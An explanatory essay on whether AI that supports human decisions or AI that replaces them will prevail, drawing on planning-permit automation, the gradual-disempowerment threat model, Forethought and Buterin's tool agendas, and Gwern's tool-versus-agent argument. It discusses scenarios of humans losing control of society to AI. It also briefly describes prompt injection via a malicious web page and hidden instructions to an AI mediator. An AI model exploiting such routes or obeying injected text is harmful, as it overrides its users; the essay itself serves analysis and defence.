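# The race between AI that amplifies human agency and AI that displaces it

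## What the two kinds of AI development are, and why they are said to race

Artificial intelligence can help people make a decision, by finding documents, testing arguments or showing what other people want, or it can make the decision for them. Companies and governments are now building both kinds of system, often on the same underlying models. Researchers disagree about which kind will shape society more and whether it matters which spreads first. The idea of a race comes from a worry that systems making decisions for people may, over years, erode people's influence over their economies, states and cultures. Systems that help people think and act together might protect that influence, but only if they arrive while people still have enough of it to protect.

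Agency is the ability of a person or group to form their own aims, make choices, and have those choices affect what happens. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well chatbots support their users' agency, similarly defines it as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". The economist Daron Acemoglu, in the abstract of a talk for the Global Priorities Institute, also ties agency to decisions that shape one's life, and warns that excessive automation may sideline people. Both descriptions concern individuals, but a group can have little agency even when its members are well informed. For example, the residents of a town may all understand the planning rules and still have no way to change them.

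Agency-amplifying AI is built or deployed to help people understand more, decide better or act together, while they still make the decisions. Agency-displacing AI is built or deployed to make decisions and do work in people's place. Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system that then acts without approval of each step. It comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the degree as a design choice and defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it run without involving its user. A highly capable agent may still have low autonomy if it has to stop and ask the user.

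"Displacing" refers only to who decides, not to whether the person is worse off. Someone who hands over a tedious task may gain time for choices that matter more to them. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) makes this point about schools, where automating tasks could increase human agency even if nobody oversees some of them. It also reports uncertainty about how best to use the time saved.

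### One garage, three arrangements

In the most modest arrangement, a homeowner asks the city for permission to build a garage, AI gathers the evidence, and an official decides. Every English council has had access to one such tool, Extract, since June 2026. It turns old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into usable data, and the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* expects it to save the average council about 255 hours of work. The planning officer can check the data against the original map and correct mistakes before deciding. If the officer refuses, the homeowner can appeal, though the UK government's *Making your appeal* advises doing so only when all else has failed. The officer still weighs the case and writes the reasons, but the tool has some influence, since an officer is unlikely to look for a tree protection order that it missed.

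Now suppose the AI recommends a decision and the official usually signs it. The British housing ministry, MHCLG, is paying £8.2 million for a prototype that could come to work this way, and officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing it in May 2026. Google DeepMind is one of the developers, and a post on its blog, *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), describes software that picks out the relevant policies, makes a first assessment of whether the proposal complies with them, summarises the consultation letters and drafts the final report, including the rationale and the conditions. The officer reviews every line, can edit the reasoning, and can approve or reject the application. The software also records its steps for later audit. The officer can still refuse and the homeowner can still appeal, so their formal powers are unchanged.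 But an officer who used to build an argument now reads a finished one, and disagreeing with it probably takes more effort than agreeing.

It is hard to tell from the published results how much the officer still decides. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that PlanAssist, apparently the same tool under a product name, cuts assessment times by up to 58%. Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, notes that nobody has independently verified the figure and that 12 more councils are getting the tool. Assessments could be that much faster because officers do less paperwork and think harder about the difficult points, or because they skim the draft and sign it. How often officers overturn the draft would be a more useful measure. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that a human officer will always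 be involved, and also gives near-instant processing of routine decisions as the long-term goal. These aims are in some tension, because an officer can't review every line of a report in an instant.

In Edmonton, Canada, the software issues the permit itself. The City of Edmonton advertises AI-driven reviews for detached garages, decks and solar panels, and for new houses in its developing areas. MunicipalInfoNet's *Edmonton first Canadian municipality to introduce automated development permits* gives the procedure for houses. The builder fills in an online form, and if the application meets the requirements and escapes a random audit, the permit comes at once. The process used to take two weeks on average. Peters and Doerksen (2025), in slides on the city's housing work, count 2,563 permits by this route between September 2024 and August 2025. An official looks at a compliant application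 only if the audit happens to draw it, so the power to refuse and the power to check have both shrunk to a sample. (The city calls all this AI, but the announcement speaks of automation, and comparing a form with a zoning rule need not involve a learned model.)

It is less clear who could reverse such a permit. Alberta's Municipal Government Act limits appeals against permits for uses that the zoning rules already allow. On that basis, the Medicine Hat Subdivision and Development Appeal Board (2026), in another Alberta city, found that it had no jurisdiction over a challenge to a 40-unit development. That case did not involve automation, and the limit is older than the software. If the limit also covers Edmonton's automatic permits, a neighbour who dislikes the garage has few ways to challenge it. In Edmonton's defence, rules of this type leave an officer little to judge anyway. The council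 made the real decision when it wrote the zoning bylaw, and it can rewrite the bylaw or switch the software off. Some of what looks like a machine's decision is therefore one that people made once, in advance, instead of case by case. That description remains fair as long as the city has staff who could take the work back.

### Why institutions have served people so far

A single city can probably absorb all this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if the same replacement goes on in every institution at once. They fear that humans would gradually lose influence over society through many small replacements of people by AI, with no single takeover. Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with deliberate misuse or with a system that suddenly turns on its makers, but in this scenario every AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

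The argument starts from the question of why economies, states and cultures serve human interests to the extent that they do. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on an implicit reason, that these systems have needed people in order to function. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so an economy that ignored people would have had neither workers nor customers. States needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Culture needed people too, because ideas could spread only through human minds, and a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them.

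AI could remove the need for people in each case. If software does the work, households stop earning wages and stop being the customers who matter to businesses. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or productive, and one with automated police doesn't depend on officers who might refuse orders. Machines can write, circulate and select songs, stories and political arguments. This could all happen without anyone intending it, since firms and governments adopt AI partly because their rivals do. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but have less and less control over society. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

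History can only partly test the claim that states look after their citizens largely because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that nobody has ever observed a state that needed no one. The closest real case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens, and which tends to answer to them less. This is suggestive, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway is a weaker counterexample than it seems, however, because it kept taxing its citizens heavily. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work and no soldiering, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, presumably because they vote. A defender can reply that these states still need everyone else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a further premise of gradual scenarios like this one, which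 is that AI progress continues without interruption.

The economy, the state and culture can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. Governments can tax AI companies and voters can remove governments, but companies can also use their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Fixing a problem in one domain can also create a problem in another. If wages collapse and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI, people can eat, but they now depend on a state that used to depend on them. If the same government then polices AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what citizens know about it. The planning department would be affected too, because a city that drew most of its revenue from data centres would have good reason to zone for them, and the residents who objected would matter less to its budget.

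*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts the loop in culture, which forms the values people bring to politics. Politics sets economic regulation, poor regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, and more AI changes culture further. The sequence is plausible, but the support for its first link is thin, because the claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections rests on one essay from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on the loop starting in any particular domain.

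The losses might also begin before anything like full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. The work of those teams may reflect human values less faithfully than people's unaided work, but win anyway because it is faster. If so, important work will drift away from what people want, even while a person is nominally in charge of all of it. The planning officer who signs the draft could be in this position.

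### Augmentation, and the order in which technologies arrive

The idea of building computers that leave decisions to people is much older than this worry. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which set out a programme for improving people's ability to understand and solve complicated problems. One of his examples was an architect who tries out a building on a screen while the computer works through the consequences of each change. Engelbart treated the person, the machine, the working methods and the training as one system to improve together. Automation, by contrast, aims to get the result without the person. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the case for augmentation for present-day AI, arguing that AI should complement human judgement and creativity and make up for weak memory and attention.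 Neither version sets a deadline for augmentation. Engelbart had no need to ask whether it would come in time, because no machine of his day could do the architect's job.

The deadline comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, he recommended differential technological development, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Bostrom doubted that anyone could block a useful technology for good, but thought that governments and funders could speed up some technologies and slow others. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many powers had such weapons. He restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

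In this dispute, the protective technologies would include forecasting tools and tools for collective bargaining, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the ways to strengthen human influence. The research organisation Forethought has a programme to get such tools built early. The order matters because these tools depend on institutions that still respond to people. A forecast that wages will collapse is useful to voters while their government needs their taxes, but an equally accurate forecast may do them no good once that need has gone.

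### What winning would mean

The race is better judged by whether people keep their influence, or can still recover it, than by counting tools against agents. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones, so a rise in use could mean either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have both lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. By that standard, Edmonton could issue every garage permit by machine without losing the race, as long as the council can rewrite the rules, stop the software and find people who know the work. An English council whose officers still sign every decision would lose if none of them could any longer reach a decision without an AI draft.

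The criterion does not specify whose influence counts. If a few hundred owners of AI companies could still steer everything, humans would in some sense remain in charge, but few other people would consider that a good outcome.

There are four main positions on what to do about this. Some people want to build empowerment tools first, and hold that deliberate effort and money can bring those tools into use early enough to keep people in control. Those who argue from competition hold that organisations that let AI decide will outperform those that wait for a person, so tools will turn into agents whatever their makers intended. Critics of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating a political or social problem as one that a better tool can solve, hold that the problem is who has power and that software will not redistribute it. Defenders of delegation hold that people can hand over many decisions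 and gain more control over what they care about, as long as they can take the decisions back.

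## The case for building empowerment tools first

People who want empowerment tools to come first believe that society can influence which uses of AI arrive early. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that profit-seeking will not automatically find the best direction, so someone has to choose it deliberately. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) blame the field's bias towards automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the intellectual culture of computer science. If they are right, the bias isn't inherent in the technology, and researchers and funders could reduce some of it.

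Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the practical argument in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want people to speed up epistemic tools, such as fact-checkers and forecasters, which help people find out what is true or likely. They also want coordination tools, which help people reach, verify or keep agreements. They add tools aimed at particular dangers, such as software that watches for new pathogens or automates research on AI safety. (These might protect people without leaving them any more decisions, so they are empowerment tools only in a loose sense.)

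### Why a few months might matter

Forethought accepts that companies will build most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, and finds it hard to imagine anyone speeding one up by decades. But markets take time, and money and talent are still flowing into AI because investors have not yet taken all the good opportunities. As a rough judgement, extra effort might speed up a fashionable or obviously profitable application by only weeks or months, but it might speed up one that few people would pay for, or that few have imagined, by many months or even years.

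A few months matter more in AI than in most industries, because models improve so fast that a toolmaker using models a few months behind the best may be working with much weaker systems. A short speed-up can also reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy arrive. For example, suppose AI agents will soon be able to flood planning consultations with convincing letters from people who don't exist, and a tool for checking whether real residents wrote the letters is in development. The dates below are invented.

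**Illustration: a three-month speed-up**

| Case | Protective tool ready | Risky capability arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Month 14 | Month 12 | Tool is two months late |
| Toolmakers gain three months | Month 11 | Month 12 | Tool is one month early |
| Toolmakers gain three months, but their work also brings the risky capability forward by two | Month 11 | Month 10 | Tool is one month late |

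The three extra months mean the tool is ready before the threat instead of after it, but side effects on the rest of AI could easily cancel that gain. A finished tool also protects nobody until people use it. If councils took three months to adopt the letter-checker, they would be exposed until month 14 even though it was ready in month 11.

Nobody knows these dates, so speeding up any single tool has only a modest chance of changing which arrives first. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the risky capability to two years after it, a three-month speed-up changes the order only when the tool would otherwise have been up to three months late, which is 3 months out of 48, or about 6%. A 6% chance could still justify a small team's work if the danger is grave enough. Even if the tool still arrives late, the speed-up shortens the time without protection.

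Finally, a team that wants to build a helpful tool can speed up its development without getting others to agree, and few people will object. Slowing a dangerous technology usually requires agreement among many companies or governments, because if one developer holds back, another can step in. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives this difference as the main reason to concentrate on acceleration. The argument is complicated by the fact that the makers of agents that replace people don't need anyone's consent either.

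### How to speed a tool up

Forethought proposes four levers, beginning with data and evaluation. A model learns a task better if it has good examples and a way to score its attempts. Someone who wanted AI that warns people off bad decisions could collect a dataset of known mistakes. Researchers who wanted to automate their own field could save the working notes they usually throw away. A good test gives developers a score to compete on. It may also let a model practise without a person marking every attempt, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Negotiation software can't practise like that until someone defines what counts as a good negotiation, so a prize for a better benchmark might achieve more than another prototype.

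Scaffolding is the software around a model that, for example, breaks a task into steps, gives the model tools and checks its output. It can improve performance substantially without any new training. The next generation of models often makes a particular scaffold unnecessary, but Forethought thinks building one can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes during a critical period or produces data that speeds up later versions.

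As AI systems take over research and development, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much compute, the processing power that AI runs on, someone assigns to it. Forethought therefore wants supporters to persuade AI companies and governments to reserve compute for the most useful tools. The claim about consent no longer holds here, because only the owner of the compute can assign it, and the owner probably has more profitable uses for it.

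People sometimes don't use an AI tool even when it works well enough. They may need a better interface, a brand they trust, or privacy technology that lets a cautious organisation try the tool without exposing its data. Institutions can also prepare before the tool is ready, so they don't lose a year to procurement and training. Preparing early may matter most for tools meant to protect democratic control, because public bodies tend to adopt software slowly, but it also depends on other people's cooperation.

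### What the tools would do for their users

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines 19 tools. They include software that shows how reliable a speaker's past statements have been and a "guardian angel" that warns people before they do something they might regret. Three of them show how much the tools differ in what they require of users and institutions.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes a forecasting tool that would work like a search engine for the future. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this vague question into several precise ones, look up how often comparable things have happened, search for recent evidence and return probabilities with an explanation. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters. But their calibration is inconsistent,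 so events they rate at 70% don't reliably happen about 70% of the time, and they often fail to notice when a question is unlike anything in their training. Forethought hopes such tools will help people notice the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described. That is the most important question here, but forecasts about it would be the least reliable, because no society has gone through the process and past frequencies would be little help.

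Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes "fast facilitation", in which an AI mediator helps a group of 3 to 300 people make a decision that everyone can live with. If the residents of a town disagreed about what to build on an old factory site, the mediator would briefly interview each person in private, map where they agree and disagree, and work out whose further input would most change that map. It would then draft a proposal, which people could approve or complain about, and revise it until it had broad support. Forethought regards this as fairly feasible, partly because a 2024 system called the Habermas Machine did a version of it that participants found useful. The mediator would have to withstand people who lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers. The council could also ignore the position the residents agreed on.

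Structured transparency for democratic oversight could let citizens check whether an institution's public claims match its own records. AI would read those records inside a sealed environment, compare them with press releases and budgets, and flag serious mismatches to human investigators without exposing the confidential documents. Forethought cites the British Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people were wrongfully prosecuted because of the faulty Horizon IT system, as an example of what such a check might catch. This tool affects power more directly than a forecaster does, which also makes it harder to introduce. The full version might need new legislation, and an uncooperative institution could tamper with the records it hands over.

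Some of the other sketches would take decisions away from people. One is an AI adjudicator for contract disputes that hears both sides, rules on what is fair and can automatically release the money or impose a penalty. People could appeal to a human, but Forethought expects they would rarely need to. This is delegation, even though both parties agree to it in advance and it helps them trade. Forethought chooses tools by whether they help society reason and coordinate, and does not require a person to be in charge of each decision.

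### Buterin's emphasis on who controls the tools

Buterin cares more about human direction and about who runs the technology. His programme is called d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to build technologies that make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks these aims support each other, because where attack is easy, people tend to end up under the power of whoever is strong enough to dominate or protect them. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which people carry pocket air testers, hospitals can make a vaccine from open-source instructions, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device recommends the safest restaurants. In this scenario, the disease dies out because most people take simple precautions without a central authority having to compel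 them.

Buterin distrusts defensive technology under central control because the central authority can itself be the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which in his account took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. But he also rejects decentralization that ignores defence. He thinks that giving everyone powerful AI when attack is easier than defence would invite either catastrophe or a protector who never gives up power.

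Buterin recommends building AI tools instead of highly autonomous agents, at least for now. In the longer run, he hopes brain–computer interfaces will join people and AI so closely that superintelligence need not leave people behind. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) compares the AI he wants to a bicycle, and the AI he fears to a car in which the passenger is supposed to fall asleep. He accepts some delegation, within limits. If someone gives an agent the key to their money and asks it to buy coffee, a malicious web page could trick it into spending the rest. The owner should therefore decide in advance what the agent may do alone and what needs confirmation from a person, or perhaps from an independent AI model. In the podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) also discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and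 the growing value of learning to think for oneself.

Buterin shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people becoming dependent on the state for income. He adds that people want their actions to matter, and don't want just to consume. But he concedes that collaborative AI is harder to scale up quickly than a few identical models in huge data centres, which is a serious weakness in a race.

Forethought describes its agenda as the AI-specific part of "def/acc", with a narrower focus on preventing existential catastrophe. It also wants people to have broad access to the tools. Unlike Buterin, it leaves the architecture open. Forethought isn't sure whether a centralised or a decentralised design would be better for software that introduces people with shared interests, and several of its sketches rely on a trusted third party. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe even when nobody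 trustworthy is in charge, so he would probably be uneasy about a plan that depended on AI companies' leaders to allocate the compute.

Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), applies this distrust to AI companies that care about safety. It criticises plan C, a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would race ahead of the others, pause just before AI became dangerously powerful, use their lead to make it safe and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin objects that anyone who believes their own intentions are good could reason the same way. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would instead spread defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage, and he sympathises with companies that release open-weight models, whose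 trained parameters anyone can download. He also suggests physically dividing a powerful model's parameters among several jurisdictions, so that no organisation holds them all. He has only medium confidence in these views.

Buterin takes the shortage of time more seriously than any other difficulty. AI safety researchers told him that building good things might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that with only a few years left, someone must also slow the bad things down. In his 2025 essay, Buterin proposed legal liability, preferably for users, because they would then demand AI that does what they intend. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permission. It would cover every chip or none, so the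 signers couldn't favour their friends. This is a large concession, because such a pause would need broad international consent and would give a few central bodies an extraordinary power, even if they could only use it against everyone at once. Forethought also accepts that slowing risky AI has a place, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective tools.

### Objections and replies

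*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, weighs the main objections. The guide draws extensively on Forethought's paper and acknowledges Vaintrob's input, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation.

One worry is that work on these tools would speed up AI in general and so bring dangerous AI sooner, as in the last row of the illustration. Forethought thinks this depends on the tool. Negotiation software is far from core AI research, so it could hasten dangerous AI only by adding to the general excitement, and it might delay it slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is riskier, because methods that work in one field may carry over to others. For such tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them early against the loss of time for society to prepare.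 80,000 Hours adds that any hype from these projects is tiny compared with the billions already going into general AI, and advises people to choose safer applications such as fact-checking. This reply is convincing for fact-checkers but weaker for forecasting, which both organisations recommend, because 80,000 Hours also fears that better forecasting could improve AI systems' ability to plan.

Another objection is that companies will build the tools anyway. Forethought concedes much of this. An early push might only replace work that investors would have funded, after which the market would return to its old path. Cheap automation might later let anyone reproduce the work, or a new generation of models might make it useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought replies that the market could take a year or two to catch up, which may be long enough. It also recommends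 focusing on tools with few paying customers, tasks that are hard to automate because they involve people or biological experiments, and datasets that remain useful when the models change.

80,000 Hours gives the example of forecasting, where traders will pay for financial predictions but there is much less money in predicting other things. It also points to the delay between developing a technology and using it. The method behind the mRNA vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, but the Covid vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The comparison is imperfect because nobody could have designed a Covid vaccine before the virus appeared, though earlier investment in trials and factories might have saved months. A harder problem is that the tools easiest to speed up often have the fewest buyers, and a tool without buyers may not spread even after someone builds it. Forethought accepts that confidential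 monitoring and structured transparency will probably need philanthropic or government funding.

The objection about small cliques is the most serious because, if it is right, coordination tools could reduce most people's influence even if they worked perfectly. AI companies could use them to collude against the public, and a small group could use them to plan a coup. Conspirators struggle to establish trust without being found out, and a system that confidentially verified each member's promises would solve that problem. Forethought also warned in 2025 that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats, or fix choices permanently before humanity is wise enough to make them. If the tools improve with more compute, rich users will also get better forecasts and better bargains than everyone else.

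Forethought answers that large groups would benefit too, and could use the same tools to organise against a clique. Small groups with clear interests already find it fairly easy to act together, so easier coordination might help the scattered majority more. Forethought also expects others to build these tools whatever it does, perhaps with less care. Some versions seem safe to promote, such as facilitation that happens in the open, but Forethought is still unsure whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall. 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. That may be true of ordinary decisions, but it is little reassurance about a coup, because one successful group is enough. Its better answer is to distribute the tools widely. It admits this may take dedicated effort, since the most powerful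 actors get the best technology by default.

### How many people should work on this

Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and that more than half could sensibly do so once the applications become important. 80,000 Hours wants only a few hundred people working on them, preferably thoughtful and entrepreneurial ones. The 30% figure roughly matches this if the field has 1,000 people, since it would mean 300 people, but in a field of 5,000 it would mean 1,500.

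80,000 Hours is cautious because the field is young, nobody is sure which projects will help, some could do harm, and there are few jobs for people who don't want to start something themselves. It would like people to pick tools that the market neglects, that don't advance dangerous capabilities and that are hard to misuse, but it admits that this is difficult to judge. It therefore prefers that a small group explore the field first and that others follow if the work looks promising. Forethought wants more people to move now because AI is advancing quickly and entering a field early has benefits. It may be right, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it could be underrating the area. If the dangerous capabilities are only a year or two away, a cautious trial period could use up most of the time that the tools were supposed to gain.

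## The case that competition favours delegation

Empowerment tools could arrive in time and still lose out, if organisations that leave decisions to people lose customers, money or battles to organisations that don't. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* was the first full statement of this view. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI, and a system that carries out its own choices an agent AI.

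The first half of the argument is economic. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination and would happily skip the driving. As software improves, the person who approves each step causes more of the delay, and eventually more of the mistakes. Chess has already gone through this. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. *Who's in Charge?* predicts a phase in which human–AI teams have the edge in other work. In chess, that phase lasted roughly a decade.

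The other half of the argument is that acting can make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by limiting itself to advice, so Gwern concludes that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. That holds only if the agent can learn when not to act.

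### How the predictions look in 2026

The commercial prediction has held up well. AI companies are deliberately building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the same reasons as Gwern, that agents make business sense and users want them. The prediction about intelligence is half right. Current models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which is how one would train a tool. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Fixed data has proved more useful than the essay suggests, but a developer who skipped reinforcement learning would fall behind.

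Gwern also expected the Pentagon to slide towards fully autonomous drones despite its promises to keep a person in the loop. Russia may have done so first. In 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. American officials still promise human control, and one told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But those decisions are getting faster. NOTUS also cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have shared the checking, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a target. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than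 people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it in initial operation by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo describes the mission as building cheap unmanned equipment in large numbers. People could still direct all of this equipment, but finding enough people would be hard. Gwern noted years ago that the US Air Force was struggling to recruit and keep enough drone pilots.

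The essay looks weakest on airliners. Gwern thought it unclear whether a human pilot still made flying safer, and Europe continues to require two.

### The human step as a bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, can be used to quantify the economic argument. Suppose a planning decision takes ten hours, of which the officer spends one reading the draft and deciding, and AI can take over the other nine. If the AI does its part *s* times faster, the whole decision becomes 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/*s*) times faster. The officer's hour remains however large *s* gets, so the process can never run more than ten times faster. In Gwern's own example, a person causes half the delay in a trading program, so the program can never run more than twice as fast.

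**Illustration: a ten-hour decision with a one-hour human review**

| Speed of the AI's part | Time with the officer | Time without the officer | Gain from removing the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1 hour 54 minutes | 54 minutes | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1 hour 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 1 hour 1 minute | 32 seconds | 112 times faster |

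The officer works at the same speed in every row, but the amount the council would gain by doing without the officer changes. At some point that gain could justify using software that is worse than the officer in other ways.

However, the cap limits only how quickly a council can decide each case, not how many cases it can handle. Ten officers can decide ten applications at once, so a council that doesn't mind an hour's wait only has to pay their salaries. Speed matters far more to a trader, who may lose a deal by being a second late. The calculation also assumes that nobody can shorten the review, but managers can have officers read a summary, check a random sample as Edmonton does, or set rules in advance and look only at exceptions. These methods all avoid the cap by having people decide less in each case, so they support Gwern's prediction more than they refute it.

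### How a small advantage spreads

Delegation could spread through an industry even if no manager ever changed their mind about it. Suppose firms that let AI decide produce 1% of an industry's output and outgrow the other firms by a factor *g* each period. The ratio of their output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows *g* times larger each period, so they produce half the industry's output after ln 99 ÷ ln *g* periods. This takes about 48 periods if *g* is 1.1, and about 18 if *g* is 1.3. The early growth looks harmless because, with *g* at 1.1, the delegating firms still produce only 9% of the output after 24 periods, half the time they need to reach 50%.

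An advantage of that size is easy to imagine. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) records a discussion among people who use AI in clinical work, some of whom worried that they were losing their skills. One participant replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." If firms could turn all of that speed into growth, their combined share would rise from 1% to 50% in about 33 periods.

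But real industries rarely offer a constant advantage, no rules and unlimited room to grow. Accidents can cancel much of the benefit. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran up ruinous losses before the staff could work out what was wrong. If accidents wiped out half of the delegating firms' output once every ten periods, then with *g* at 1.1 their average advantage would fall from 10% a period to about 2.6%, and they would need about 177 periods to reach half the industry. Growth can also stop early if the remaining customers insist on a person, as many might for a judge or a therapist. And the model fits public bodies badly, because a council that decides slowly doesn't lose territory to a faster one.

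However, imitation may spread delegation much faster than the calculation implies. A firm loses its lead once its rivals copy it, but by then they are delegating too. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the advantage itself to grow. Firms can copy AI workers cheaply and run them day and night. Employers pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people but have few such duties for software, though governments could change that. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary when it comes. The paper also draws on Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's description of a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because people slow the deals down. A firm that kept its people would then lose trading partners as well as being slower.

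### From delegation to lost skill

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that if delegation turns out badly, people may be unable to take the decisions back. Sahoo imagines governments that rely on AI as capable as people, and that attend to visible crises while neglecting slow problems. Under pressure from these crises, institutions bypass careful human deliberation because it seems too slow. People who no longer make decisions lose the expertise and standing to challenge those made by AI, which makes further delegation look sensible. Eventually, in this scenario, citizens still vote and officials still sign decisions, but nobody has the competence to choose differently.

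In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Procedures for contesting decisions, together with minimum levels of attention for important problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from a model of institutions that don't exist yet, so they are poor forecasts. The simulation is more useful for showing that an appeals procedure might fail because it needs skilled people to run it.

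Some experimental evidence suggests that people lose skill when they rely on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away without warning. In the fractions test, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who never had one, and they gave up more often. The clinical workers in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* described something similar, including a physicist who sometimes doubted their own judgement even when they disagreed with the AI. Interviews can't measure how common this is, and results from fractions problems may not apply to work as complex as running a planning department.

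More importantly, the trials don't show whether people could recover the skill with practice, and Sahoo's conclusion depends on recovery being too expensive. He argues that institutions facing one crisis after another won't pay to rebuild expertise, since the money would compete with urgent problems and with AI that already does the job. That seems plausible for a planning department but not for every institution. Airlines, for example, keep paying for simulator training in emergencies that most pilots will never face, largely because the law requires it. Sahoo recommends similar safeguards, with protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions themselves. His reason is that people lose the ability to govern if they don't use it, whether or not they decide better than AI.

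### Whether a required human decision can last

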